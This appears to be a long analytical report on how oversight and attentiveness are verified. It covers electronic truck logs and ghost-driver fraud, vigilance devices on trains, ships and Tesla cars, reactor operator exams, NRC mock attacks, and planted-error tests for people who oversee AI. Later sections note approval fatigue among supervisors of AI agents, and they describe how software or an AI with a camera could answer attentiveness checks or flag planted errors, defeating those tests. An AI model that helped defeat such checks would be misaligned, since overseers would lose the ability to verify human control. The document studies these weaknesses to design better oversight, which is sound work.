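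The device records when the engine ran and when, where and how far the truck moved. The driver reports who he is and what he did while the truck was parked. He can log three hours of unloading as rest so that they don't count toward the weekly limit, and a night in the sleeper berth counts as rest whether or not he slept. The log is good evidence that someone drove the truck and weaker evidence of who it was, but it doesn't show whether the driver was alert.

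### A driver who did not exist

At 1:36 a.m. on December 16, 2022, a Triton Logistics truck running on cruise control at 65 mph hit a party bus near Williamsburg, Virginia, killing three people on the bus. FreightWaves' *Inside DOT’s New ELD Approval Overhaul, What Changed and Why It Matters* reported that the truck was operating under a "ghost driver" scheme managed from Lithuania.

The log for that day showed two drivers sharing the truck, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious accidents, found no evidence of a second one. According to *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System* (Lockridge, 2025), a driver who ran out of hours stopped and telephoned the company's hours-of-service department. Staff there logged him out and logged in an invented driver, and he carried on driving. FMCSA later established that this was not an isolated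 case.

Triton falsified the login, which the device had no way to check, and did not need to tamper with the engine data. A simple test of the log's arithmetic would not expose this kind of fraud either. Suppose a driver covers 1,100 miles, which takes about 17 hours at 65 mph. Deleting six of those hours would make the truck appear to average 100 mph, but adding a fake co-driver makes the log show two people driving about eight and a half hours each at a normal speed. To catch that, an inspector has to check outside the log whether the second person holds a licence, draws a wage or is in the truck.

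The NTSB recommended that FMCSA require device providers to keep an audit log, a separate history of changes to the records. The log would show the date, time and author of every driver login, along with licence numbers and changes to the list of active drivers. Triton's chief executive and its hours-of-service manager denied knowing about the scheme to log in invented drivers, according to Transflo's *More Stringent ELD Requirements Are Here, and More Are Coming*. An audit log could have shown which office account logged them in, and an inspector might have noticed one account doing this for many trucks at night.

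An audit log is much less useful if the provider takes part in the fraud, because the provider would keep that log too. Sending FMCSA a live copy would prevent later edits, but a corrupt provider could still send false data from the start. Nuclear plants could likewise send the NRC a live copy of their door data.

### Providers that certify their own devices

Some providers of electronic logs appear to help falsify them. Jeremy Disbrow, an inspection specialist at the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, whose members include roadside inspectors, said that falsified logs "usually look perfect". He said that in many cases the provider also alters shipping papers and other supporting documents to match. Those documents were inspectors' best independent records when drivers kept logs on paper.

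FMCSA had foreseen that the office computers would matter. Its revised proposal, *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2014), counted any central system that a carrier or vendor used to manage or store the data as part of the device. But FMCSA let manufacturers certify that their own products met the specification, and for years it added devices to its public register without testing them, validating the software or inspecting the hardware. Since the carrier chooses and pays for the device, a provider can win customers by making cheating easy. This conflict of interest is common when checkers are paid by those they check.

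This moved the weak point from the driver to the provider. A driver with a paper log had to falsify his own record one day at a time, while a provider with access to the stored data can falsify a whole fleet's records from another country. According to CCJ's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* (2026), drivers at Extra Mile International, a carrier with 200 trucks, said in sworn statements that their device came with an editing service that routinely gave them extra hours on demand. As at Triton, much of the evidence came from drivers, who know how long they have driven even when every document is false.

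In December 2025 FMCSA began to vet applications before listing a device. Its staff verify the applicant's contact details, review the device's technical specifications and pictures, and compare the application with lists of active and revoked products. They can approve the application, ask for more information, review it further or refuse it. This should stop some providers from re-registering a banned device under a new name, which one fleet owner, Zach Meiborg, said they could do within a week. Manufacturers still certify their own devices, and FMCSA still does not test them.

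FMCSA has removed far more devices since then. It revoked 21 in 2024 (FreightWaves, *Revoked ELDs up 62% so far in 2025*, 2025) and 38 in 2025 (Gallagher, *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors*, 2026). The total since January 2025 had reached 95 by August 2026 (Overdrive, *Revoked ELD maker reveals 'huge' demand for HOS-cheat devices*), which implies another 57 in 2026. Then on November 12 FMCSA took 133 devices off the register in a single action. It revoked 121 of them, and the providers withdrew the other 12.

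*FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) lists FMCSA's allegations against some of these providers. Some let carriers phone a support line to erase driving time and create false rest periods while the truck was on the road. Others uploaded falsified logs during roadside inspections. Some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 mph, presumably because someone had shortened the driving time without changing the distance. FMCSA could detect such logs automatically by dividing miles by hours.

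The rising count probably reflects both more fraud and a more determined search for it, so it is weak evidence of how common cheating is. Revoking devices one at a time may also be less effective than the count makes it appear. Overdrive found that one batch of five revoked devices shared technology with 166 others. CCJ's *White-labeled and vulnerable* reported that roughly three-quarters of registered devices have common hardware and software. A carrier whose device is revoked can therefore buy a nearly identical one under another brand. It has 60 days to do so, and its drivers may use paper logs in the meantime.

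The American Trucking Associations, the main trade body for carriers, wants independent certification. FMCSA has been considering wider changes to its device rule since 2022 and has asked for comments on certification, among other subjects. It planned to publish a proposal in May 2026, then moved the target to November, according to Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging*. The proposal does not seem to have appeared by mid-November.

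### Testing in Canada and Europe

Canada requires an approved third party to verify each device before carriers can use it. The government also publishes the tests. For example, Transport Canada's *Electronic Logging Device Test Procedure Corrections* refers to mandatory tests of whether the device can connect to an engine computer and receive data through each of several standard links.

Such tests would probably keep out a device that did not work or had an obvious editing function. They are less likely to catch a provider that changes its software after passing, or one of its employees who edits the database directly. Even a device that worked as intended in a Canadian laboratory would accept an invented co-driver if it let the carrier create accounts freely.

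The European equivalent, the tachograph, makes it harder to invent a co-driver. Each driver inserts a personal card issued by a public authority, so a carrier that wants a second name in the log needs a second real card, which drivers have borrowed from colleagues. European limits also differ: drivers may normally drive no more than nine hours a day, and no more than four and a half hours without a break. *Discovering and Explaining Driver Behaviour under HoS Regulations* (2023) presents software that reads tachograph records, finds breaches of the limits and identifies their cause. The software could save inspectors a great deal of work on accurate records, but it would find no breach in a well-falsified one.

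### Drivers' objections

Many drivers dislike the devices for reasons unrelated to cheating, such as privacy. A long-haul driver lives in his truck for days at a time, so a record of where it stops partly records his private life. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* argues that the mandate also became the basis for much wider surveillance by employers. It compares the rule to a law requiring everyone to carry a phone that makes calls. In practice, people would have to buy smartphones, which can also take photographs and track them. Logging devices likewise often come bundled with other ways to monitor drivers.

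Under FMCSA's rule, the device records location only to within about a mile, or about 10 miles when the driver is using the truck for personal travel. In 2016 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by the owner-operators' association that the mandate was an unreasonable search. FMCSA's *General FAQ’s* (2017) explains that the rule prohibits harassment based on data from the device or connected technology, and gives drivers a way to complain. But the rule defines harassment narrowly, as pressure that would make a driver break the hours limits or drive while ill or tired, so an employer can still use the data to question a driver about a 40-minute lunch.

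The objection also affects how well the log can work. A camera or fingerprint reader at login would be the most direct way to catch a ghost driver, but it would intrude further on the drivers being watched, most of whom are honest.

Drivers also complain that the limits are too rigid. With a paper log, a driver who ran out of hours ten minutes from a safe parking place could drive there and slightly understate the driving time. An electronic device records the extra ten minutes as a violation. The 14-hour window also keeps running during traffic jams and warehouse delays, which drivers cannot control.

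FMCSA has been willing to consider looser limits on drivers' hours, but not a return to paper logs. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Hours of Service Pilot Programs* (2026) described two trials due in 2027, one letting drivers pause the 14-hour clock and the other letting them split their rest in new ways. A drivers' group had asked FMCSA to let its members keep paper logs if their carriers randomly audited themselves. FMCSA refused in 2026, according to the compliance consultancy Trucksafe, because Congress had mandated the devices and the group had not shown that its plan would be as safe. The refusal makes sense as far as the records are concerned, since carriers would have been checking themselves. It is less clear whether the devices have made the roads safer.

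### Fewer violations, but not fewer crashes

In 2015 the Department of Transportation estimated that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested whether this had happened. They used about four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018 to compare the period before the mandate with the periods of light enforcement, from December 2017, and strict enforcement, from April 2018. They also compared carriers by size. Most of the largest carriers already had electronic logs, so they served as a comparison group for the small carriers that had to switch.

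*Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, published in MHL News, reports that the most serious hours violations fell by roughly 36% soon after the electronic logging device (ELD) mandate took effect and by more than 50% under strict enforcement. Crashes, however, rose by 11.6% among independent owner-operators and by 9% among carriers with two to 20 trucks, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Inspectors also recorded more unsafe driving at carriers of every size, with larger increases at the small and medium-sized ones that had not used the devices before.

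The researchers explain this with offence displacement, the idea from criminology that when monitoring makes one offence harder, people may switch to a less closely monitored one. A driver who can no longer hide an extra hour at the wheel can try to cover the same distance by speeding. If a warehouse delay leaves him nine hours to drive, he can cover 540 miles at 60 mph or 630 at 70. At $2.34 a mile, an average rate that FreightWaves reported about five years after the mandate, the extra 90 miles would bring in about $210.

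The evidence on crashes is weaker than the evidence on compliance. The study covers less than ten months of the mandate, and drivers may have adapted later. Freight was also busy in 2018, and small carriers could have had more crashes partly because they took on more work. Before the mandate, carriers with electronic logs in more of their trucks tended to have fewer crashes and violations, but they had chosen to buy the devices and may have been more careful anyway. Still, crashes at small carriers apparently rose relative to those at large ones, when they should have fallen if the devices had quickly produced anything like the safety gains the government expected.

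A more recent analysis suggests that false logs are a warning sign. *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance found a 56% higher rate of reportable crashes among fleets caught tampering with their devices than among comparison fleets. The finding is consistent with the earlier study, because tired drivers and hurried drivers can both crash. It does not show that tampering caused the difference, since a carrier willing to falsify logs may also neglect its brakes.

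Some of the fall in violations may not be real, because a log with a convincing ghost driver shows no violation and is counted as compliant. Better records can therefore raise measured compliance without improving safety, either because people falsify them more skilfully or because honest drivers speed to make up lost time.

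## Devices that test whether an operator is paying attention

An electronic log can show that a truck was moving, but not that its driver was awake. Railways, shipowners and carmakers have tried to check that operators are awake with devices that require them to respond. If the operator doesn't respond, the device stops the machine or calls for help.

These devices deal with both incapacity, where the operator cannot act at all (for example, after a heart attack or in deep sleep), and inattention, where the operator could act but is not following what the machine does. A missed button press is good evidence of incapacity because an unconscious operator cannot press the button, but a press is poor evidence of attention because a daydreaming operator usually can.

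| Device | Signal it accepts | What follows without the signal | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dead man's control (train) | Steady pressure on a pedal or handle | Immediate emergency braking | A conscious driver who is not watching the line |
| Vigilance button (train) | A press within a set time | A light, a sound, then braking | A driver who presses from habit |
| Bridge watch alarm (ship) | A press or other activity on the bridge within a set time | A light, a sound on the bridge, then an alarm elsewhere on the ship | An officer who responds without looking out |
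| Steering sensor (car) | Slight force on the wheel | Warnings of increasing urgency | Hands on the wheel, eyes elsewhere |
| Cabin camera (car) | Face or eyes directed at the road | Warnings of increasing urgency | Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere |

### The pedal at Waterfall

On January 31, 2003, a passenger train from Sydney to Port Kembla overturned on a curve near Waterfall, in New South Wales, killing the driver and six of the 47 passengers. The official investigation report, the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, found a high probability that a medical condition had incapacitated the driver shortly after he left Waterfall station. The train kept accelerating at full power and reached the curve at about 117 km/h, against a limit of 60 km/h.

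The train had a dead man's control for this situation. The driver had to hold a foot pedal in a middle position or keep a handle twisted. If he released both, the emergency brakes came on at once. Pressing the pedal too hard also triggered them, presumably to detect a driver who had slumped onto it.

The pedal was flawed because a heavy man's resting legs could hold it in place. On the trains that investigators measured, setting the pedal took 84 to 96 newtons of force, but it did not release until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons. The driver weighed about 118 kg. When police volunteers of his height and weight pretended to be unconscious in a simulator, the weight of their legs kept the pedal in place.

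An instructor had warned the railway about this in 1988, after noticing that his own legs could hold the pedal down. The manufacturer first replied that it could not reproduce the problem, but conceded in 1991 that it was theoretically possible for a driver weighing more than 115 kg. Investigators found no evidence that the railway had made the system safer in the 12 years before the accident.

Routine checks would not have revealed the flaw. In the only documented method for the 90-day inspection, an engineer pressed the pedal until a light came on. This showed that a conscious person could operate the pedal, but nobody checked whether an unconscious person would release it. The system also passed its functional tests after the crash.

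Some healthy drivers had also defeated the pedal by wedging an object against it. Investigators examined a random sample of 29 cars and found wear marks consistent with this in all of them, although maintenance staff may have caused some of the marks. An inspector could have looked for these marks years earlier, and they were probably better evidence than anything drivers would have admitted.

Some other trains in the state had a vigilance control, which starts a timer and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond to a light and then a sound. A study for the public inquiry into the accident concluded that a vigilance control would have slowed the train in time. However, only the more advanced versions, which adjust to the train's speed and the driver's tasks, could complete this cycle in under 60 seconds. A train could get into danger faster than that, so the NSW Ministry of Transport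 did not consider the vigilance control a fully reliable substitute for the pedal.

The railway also relied on the guard at the other end of the train, but had not trained guards to recognise when a train was speeding. Some junior guards were reluctant to challenge drivers.

Automatic train protection can brake a speeding train whatever the driver is doing. The Waterfall inquiry's recommendation on it was still open in March 2020, according to ONRSR's *Report No 40 Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Incident* (2020), an annual progress report from Australia's rail safety regulator. Such a system probably protects passengers better than any test of the driver, but it also makes the driver less necessary, so it does not serve a rule meant to keep a human in control.

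### The alarm key on NCL Salten

At 5:06 a.m. on May 22, 2025, the 135-metre container ship NCL Salten ran ashore in Trondheim, Norway, a few metres from a house. The officer on watch, who was alone on the bridge, said he had fallen asleep. Rules on rest hours are supposed to prevent such exhaustion, and a bridge watch alarm to detect it when those rules fail. The officer said he had heard no alarm. Inspectors confirmed that it had been switched off, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025).

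The captain had not switched the alarm on when the ship left port. When he went off watch at midnight, he took its key with him, so nobody else could switch it on. In August 2026 a Norwegian court gave him a suspended 30-day prison sentence (Levold, 2026, *Kapteinen på «NCL Salten» dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtinga*). The officer denied negligence, and his trial was expected that autumn.

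The captain told the court that he forgot the alarm because a problem with the ship's cargo and draught had distracted him, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Kapteinen dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtingen på Byneset*. The court found him inattentive but not deliberately careless or indifferent. The key was presumably meant to keep a tired officer from disabling the alarm, but that night it prevented the officer from turning it on.

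The Norwegian Maritime Authority thought the alarm might have prevented the grounding. The captain's lawyer replied that the ship was going so fast that the accident could have happened anyway, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Grunnstøtingen på Byneset*. International standards let the captain set the alarm's interval at between three and 12 minutes. At its reported speed of 16 knots, the ship covered about 1.5 km in three minutes and 6 km in 12, so if an officer dozed off close to shore, the ship could have run aground before any alarm sounded. But the police prosecutor said that the ship had been without active control for a prolonged period, according to Skurtveit (2026), in *Kaptein og styrmann er tiltalte etter konteinarskipet gjekk på land i Trondheim*. If so, the alarm would probably have had time to wake the officer or summon someone else.

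An inspector who tests such an alarm in port learns whether it works, but not whether the crew uses it at sea. To check its use, the inspector needs a record of when it was on, preferably one that the ship transmits ashore during the voyage. An alarm that started automatically whenever the ship was under way would also not have depended on the captain remembering to turn it on.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

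Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and keeps its distance from traffic, but the driver must supervise it and be ready to take over. To check that the driver is paying attention, the car senses force on the steering wheel, and many cars also watch the driver with a cabin camera. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) spent nearly three years investigating whether these checks were good enough. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role, according to Auto Dealer Today.

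Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to update their software. According to NHTSA, Tesla conceded in its filing that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The update included stricter checks on attention. It could also suspend a driver from using automatic steering after repeated lapses, according to the recall text quoted by Teslarati. Unlike a buzzer, suspension gives drivers a reason to pay attention. It is practical in a car because the driver can still steer by hand, but automation would be harder to withdraw on most ships and reactors.

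NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, concluding that a "weak driver engagement system" had left a "critical safety gap" (Carrier Management, 2024). It immediately opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Tesla had told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the fix and that drivers could easily reverse it.

In a letter to Tesla that May, NHTSA listed 20 crashes of cars that already had the new software. In five of them, the driver had apparently overridden the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on. This may be a side effect of checking attention through the steering wheel, since a driver who pushes the wheel too hard when prompted can switch off the automatic steering without realising it.

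Without knowing how far the updated cars had travelled, nobody can tell from 20 crashes whether the new software reduced the risk. The agency's tests are more informative. With the cabin camera covered, its laboratory found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible.

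### Why people respond without paying attention

People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed noticeably more of these after the first half-hour. Researchers have since found similar declines in many monitoring tasks, and call the effect the vigilance decrement.

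A prompt can interrupt the decline in attention, but responding to it is much easier than monitoring. A train driver hears a sound and presses a button, and the right response is the same whether the line ahead is clear or blocked. After a few thousand repetitions, he can do it without thinking about the train. A colleague can also wake a sleeping operator in time to respond, as some security guards did for one another's radio checks.

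More frequent prompts catch more lapses but become routine faster. Suppose an operator stops paying attention for 20 seconds at a random moment. A prompt every three minutes has a one-in-nine chance of falling within that lapse, and one every 12 minutes has a one-in-36 chance. Over an eight-hour shift, the first schedule interrupts him 160 times and the second 40. Even the frequent schedule misses most lapses this short, and the interruptions give him a good reason to want the device switched off.

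Designers can make these devices less annoying by letting ordinary work reset the timer, so that a driver who has just moved the brake lever doesn't also have to press a button. Unpredictable timing makes prompts harder to anticipate, but operators can still answer them by reflex. Even with both changes, pressing the button isn't evidence that the operator understands what is happening.

People who supervise AI agents seem to have the same problem. An agent that writes software may ask its user for permission before each significant step, which works much like a vigilance button. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face many such requests stop looking closely at what they approve. The paper cites research in which experienced developers took shortcuts. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to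 what it would do, and some assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

Mitchell and colleagues link this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does by itself, the less practice and awareness its operator has when something goes wrong. Their remedies include rotating supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions. Their position paper reports no experiment of its own and relies partly on users' accounts of being bored. A more direct test would plant errors in an agent's work and measure how many its supervisors caught in the first hour and in the fourth.

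### Asking questions about the plant

A better prompt might ask something that only a person monitoring the plant could answer. Instead of pressing a button, a reactor operator might have to say which pump had started in the past ten minutes, or whether a tank's level was rising. If each question had four possible answers, someone guessing would get one question right a quarter of the time, but three in a row less than 2% of the time.

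Airports already test security screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. The test is part of the job, so a screener can't pass it by reflex. Screeners also see weapons more often, which may help them stay alert. Doing this on a reactor's control panel would be riskier, because an operator might act on a false reading.

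An operator who has been reading a magazine can also look up at the panel when a question appears and find the answer. A short deadline makes this harder, as does asking about a recent change instead of a current value, but modern control rooms also display recent trends. A correct answer may then show only that the operator can find information quickly, though that is still more than a button press shows.

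Software could also answer for the operator. The device needs the correct answer to mark his response, and it normally gets that answer from the plant's own sensors. Any other program with access to the same data can therefore work out the answer and imitate a person's delays and occasional mistakes. The device could ask about things that no sensor measures, such as the colour of a tag hung on a valve that morning, but an AI system with a camera could read the tag. A worker wearing an earpiece, like those in Cotra and Lee's scenario, could then repeat the answer he heard.

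An employer that wants its operators awake can keep phones out of the control room and use the device's questions to catch people who are drifting off. But an employer that has replaced its operators with software will let the software answer, so an outside inspector would have to ask the questions in person, without warning, after checking that the operator had no earpiece or screen to help him.

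## Exams, drills and mock attacks as tests of competence

An operator can be alert and still not know what to do. Most staffing rules address this by requiring a licence, but a licence only shows that the operator once passed an exam. A US reactor operator's licence lasts six years, and many operators never face a serious accident in that time.

Skills fade when automation takes away the chance to practice them, as Bainbridge warned. In 2014 the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and his colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and had them fly with less automation than usual. The pilots could still scan the instruments and fly by hand fairly well. They had more trouble with the thinking that computers normally did for them, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. An inspector who checks only whether operators can work the controls could therefore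 miss the skills most likely to have faded.

US reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep their licences active, under eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before resuming the job. But the rule counts time on shift, so an operator can satisfy it in a quarter when the reactor runs steadily and nothing goes wrong.

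### Requalifying reactor operators

Section 55.59 of the same rules also requires operators to requalify at least every 24 months. They take a written exam every two years and an operating test every year. They also practise many manoeuvres and responses to faults, using a simulator for those they cannot perform at the plant. Every year they practise starting up and shutting down the reactor and coping with a loss of coolant or electrical power, and every two years they practise handling rarer problems, such as control rods that will not move. The NRC added requirements for simulator tests in 1987, according to the Federal Register (1994).

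The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* describes the version of the exam that the agency runs itself. Operators have three hours for the written part and need 80% to pass, with no rounding up. Each then performs five tasks, at least two in the control room or simulator and at least two elsewhere in the plant. A crew also works through two simulator scenarios of about an hour each. If an operator begins to make a mistake, examiners count it against that operator even if a colleague corrects it, so the crew's skill does not conceal an individual's errors.

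Examiners have to define failure precisely. In an example from the NRC, a task requires the operator to start a pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. An operator could wait until the pressure reached zero and still meet that standard, so examiners also need to set a lower limit.

An operator must pass every part of the NRC's exam to continue licensed work. If an operator fails, the NRC may require more training and proof that the operator has completed it. Each company's programme must also include accelerated retraining for operators whose results show they need it.

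Companies now run most of these exams themselves. The NRC stopped requiring operators to pass an NRC-run requalification exam in March 1994, according to its *Information Notice No. 95-24* (1995). The agency can still run its own exam instead of accepting a company's certificate. The notice warned other plants about weaknesses that NRC inspectors had found in requalification programmes.

### Keeping the questions secret

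An exam is poor evidence of competence if the candidates have seen the questions. Companies may write the exams for new operators themselves, subject to NRC approval, but anyone who learns an exam's contents must sign a security agreement and may not coach the candidates. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Program Feedback* (2021) responds to a complaint that this restriction ties up too many instructors, and to a request to reuse practical tasks the next day if candidates promise not to discuss them. The NRC refused to relax either rule. It also considered whether a locked exam room needs a solid ceiling, and advised locking the papers in a cabinet if somebody could climb over the wall unnoticed.

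These precautions are mainly meant to prevent accidental leaks. The NRC does not expect companies to protect exams against deliberate acts such as hacking. The precautions would also do little to stop a company that wanted unqualified operators to pass, since the company may have written the questions.

Candidates have cheated even when the NRC set the exam. In 1981 its staff noticed suspiciously similar answers from two shift supervisors at Three Mile Island, whose owner was trying to restart the undamaged reactor. The NRC made the plant's operators take the exam again.

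A larger case came to light in January 2014 at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, where officers stand ready to launch nuclear missiles. Some officers had been texting one another the answers to their monthly written tests. Investigators found the messages while looking into illegal drugs. The Air Force eventually implicated nearly half of the base's launch officers and removed nine commanders.

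The launch officers needed 90% to pass, but many believed that their careers depended on scoring 100%. When the Air Force retested officers at all three missile bases, about 95% passed. Most of those who cheated probably knew enough to pass honestly, but their commanders could not tell which ones did. The Air Force then began marking the monthly tests only as pass or fail.

### How a mock attack works

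Nuclear plants must also staff guard posts, and a written exam is a poor test of how guards would respond to an armed attack. The NRC therefore tests the guards with force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attacking team tries to reach and "destroy" vital equipment.

The attackers aim for a target set, which the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* defines as the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core seriously or uncover spent fuel. Because a target set can include operator actions, attackers might succeed partly by keeping operators from doing their jobs.

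The plant knows about the exercise in advance. NRC inspectors first spend a week there, studying its defences and choosing the attacks with advice from US special forces. The attackers then plan each attack in detail and rehearse it. The company also receives the plans, because it has to organise the referees, and it may object to anything it considers unrealistic. Inspectors return two weeks later, or three weeks later from 2027, according to an NRC background paper. The attackers come from two standing teams, one managed by the industry's trade association and the other by two plant owners, under NRC supervision.

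Both sides use blanks and laser equipment that records hits. A separate shift of guards continues to protect the plant, so the company must provide two guard forces at once. The NRC has scored the results as follows:

| Result | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Effective | The guards protected the target set |
| Marginal | The attackers "destroyed" part of the target set |
| Ineffective | The attackers "destroyed" all of it |
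| Indeterminate | Something went wrong with the exercise, so nobody could judge the outcome |

In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises, including some at a fuel factory. It judged 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. No year since 2018 has had more than two ineffective exercises.

### The compromised test at Y-12

A mock attack is a much weaker test if the guards know the plan. In June 2003, guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, defeated all four attacks in an exercise. Computer simulations had predicted that they would lose at least two, and the federal manager of the site thought the result looked too good. The US Energy Department's inspector general reported in January 2004 that two members of the guard force had seen the simulations shortly before the exercise. He concluded that the results were tainted and unreliable.

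Current and former guards also told his investigators about cheating that went back to the 1980s. They said managers had learned in advance which building the attackers would target and swapped in their best guards. Some guards had covered their laser sensors with tape or mud, or removed the batteries, so they could not be "killed".

The simulations were useful because they gave the manager an independent prediction to compare with the result. Without them, the guards' four victories would probably have looked like evidence that the guard force was excellent. Y-12 had a similar problem again in 2012. A few weeks after three peace protesters broke into the site, inspectors who had come to test the guards' knowledge found a copy of the test in a patrol vehicle.

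### The end of NRC-led exercises

In early April 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided that the agency will stop running mock attacks after the current three-year cycle, which ends in 2028. Under their decision memo, each plant will have one NRC-run exercise during this cycle, and inspectors will also watch one run by the company. After the cycle ends, inspectors will only watch one company-run exercise. The agency's staff must explain by June 2028 how the change will work.

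The NRC staff's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) would instead have kept two NRC-run exercises in a single visit and ended the observation of company-run ones. The staff argued that a single exercise might finish quickly or test only one narrow route of attack. Two exercises are also more likely to expose a weak guard force. A force that would lose half of all attacks has a 50% chance of getting through one exercise without a loss but only a 25% chance of getting through two.

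The staff's plan would also cut the hours inspectors spend on security at each site. Where the table gives a range, the higher figure applies if the NRC writes the attack scenarios and the lower one if the company does.

| Security inspection | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NRC-run mock attacks | 131 | 48 to 69 |
| Cybersecurity | 35 | 21 |
| Everything else | 121 | 80 |
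| Total | 287 | 149 to 170 |

These figures are based on two NRC-run exercises per visit, so the commissioners' changes will alter them somewhat. The cut is in addition to the 38% reduction in other reactor inspections. Resident inspectors have also taken over a yearly check of daily security work, including guard staffing. The NRC's *Security Operations* (2026), in force since July, allows 16 to 24 hours for this check.

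The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) presents the changes as a way to focus on the most important security work with about half the resources. Before the vote, NRC chairman Nieh described nuclear plants as among the country's best-protected industrial sites, according to E&E News' *US nuclear regulator defends end of post-9/11 security posture*. Senior NRC official Jeremy Groom argued in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) that companies would make the mock attacks more realistic because they know their own plants. He said the NRC would still choose the target.

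Lyman (2026) criticizes the decision in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, noting that guards at 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 failed to stop the mock attackers, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. He considers the decision legally dubious because a 2005 law requires the NRC to hold exercises at least every three years and to limit conflicts of interest. In a statement in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), he predicts that the new exercises will be a "stage-managed event".

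Guards have almost certainly improved since 1998, although the old and new failure rates are not directly comparable because the NRC has changed both the assumed threat and the tests. But most of that improvement came while the NRC was running the exercises, so it is weak evidence that guards will stay as good without them. According to the NRC background paper, the exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors cannot readily find in written security plans. Groom is probably right that companies can design more realistic attacks, but people who know where a plant is weakest can also steer an exercise away from that weakness.

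The NRC is also dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective", and a lost exercise will no longer count as a violation by itself. The staff thought the labels encouraged both sides to treat the exercise as a contest and argue over the scenarios. Pressure for perfect scores encouraged cheating at Malmstrom, which lends this argument some support, but the Air Force kept a pass mark. The NRC's annual report to Congress will no longer count the exercises that guards lost, so the public will find it harder to tell whether security has declined.

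### Planting errors to test people who oversee AI

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring and medicine. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its decisions and stop it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance.

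The easier way to test an overseer's competence is with a checklist. An auditor might confirm that the overseer has had adequate training, that someone has warned him about trusting the system too much, and that there is a stop button. An overseer who approves everything could still pass. The other way is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers measure whether they notice faulty outputs and step in when they should. This tests competence much more directly, but specialists have to design it and interpret the results. The results may not apply to another workplace, and someone has to decide whether to repeat the experiment whenever the software or the staff change.

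Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. This could miss the worst cases, because a company with well-kept training records but inattentive overseers would clearly pass the checklist. Choosing some workplaces at random for experiments would be safer.

The examiner can test the overseer by planting known errors among the system's normal outputs. The examiner also has to count how many correct outputs the overseer rejects, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error. Small tests give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If an overseer catches 18 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%.

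Software could defeat this test by showing the overseer what to reject, just as it could defeat the questioning of a reactor operator by supplying the answers. The examiner therefore has to make sure the overseer has no such help.

### Surprise, realism and cost

A reactor crew knows when its simulator test will take place and that something will go wrong. The test shows how well the crew performs when it expects trouble, which may be much better than how it would perform at 4 a.m. after a month of quiet shifts. An inspector could instead send a crew to the simulator without warning in the middle of a shift, but the company would need a second licensed crew ready to take over the reactor. A surprise mock attack is even harder to arrange, because guards who did not know about it might use live ammunition.

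An inspector can run a surprise test with few resources if he accepts less realism. For example, he might walk into the control room at night and ask an operator what he would do if a particular pump failed. This needs no simulator or relief crew. It tests whether the operator knows the procedure, but not whether he could carry it out under pressure with several alarms sounding.

Tests of AI oversight are hard to make realistic mainly because serious errors may be rare in actual work. People are more likely to miss things that appear rarely. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. A short test with many errors will therefore probably overstate an overseer's competence.

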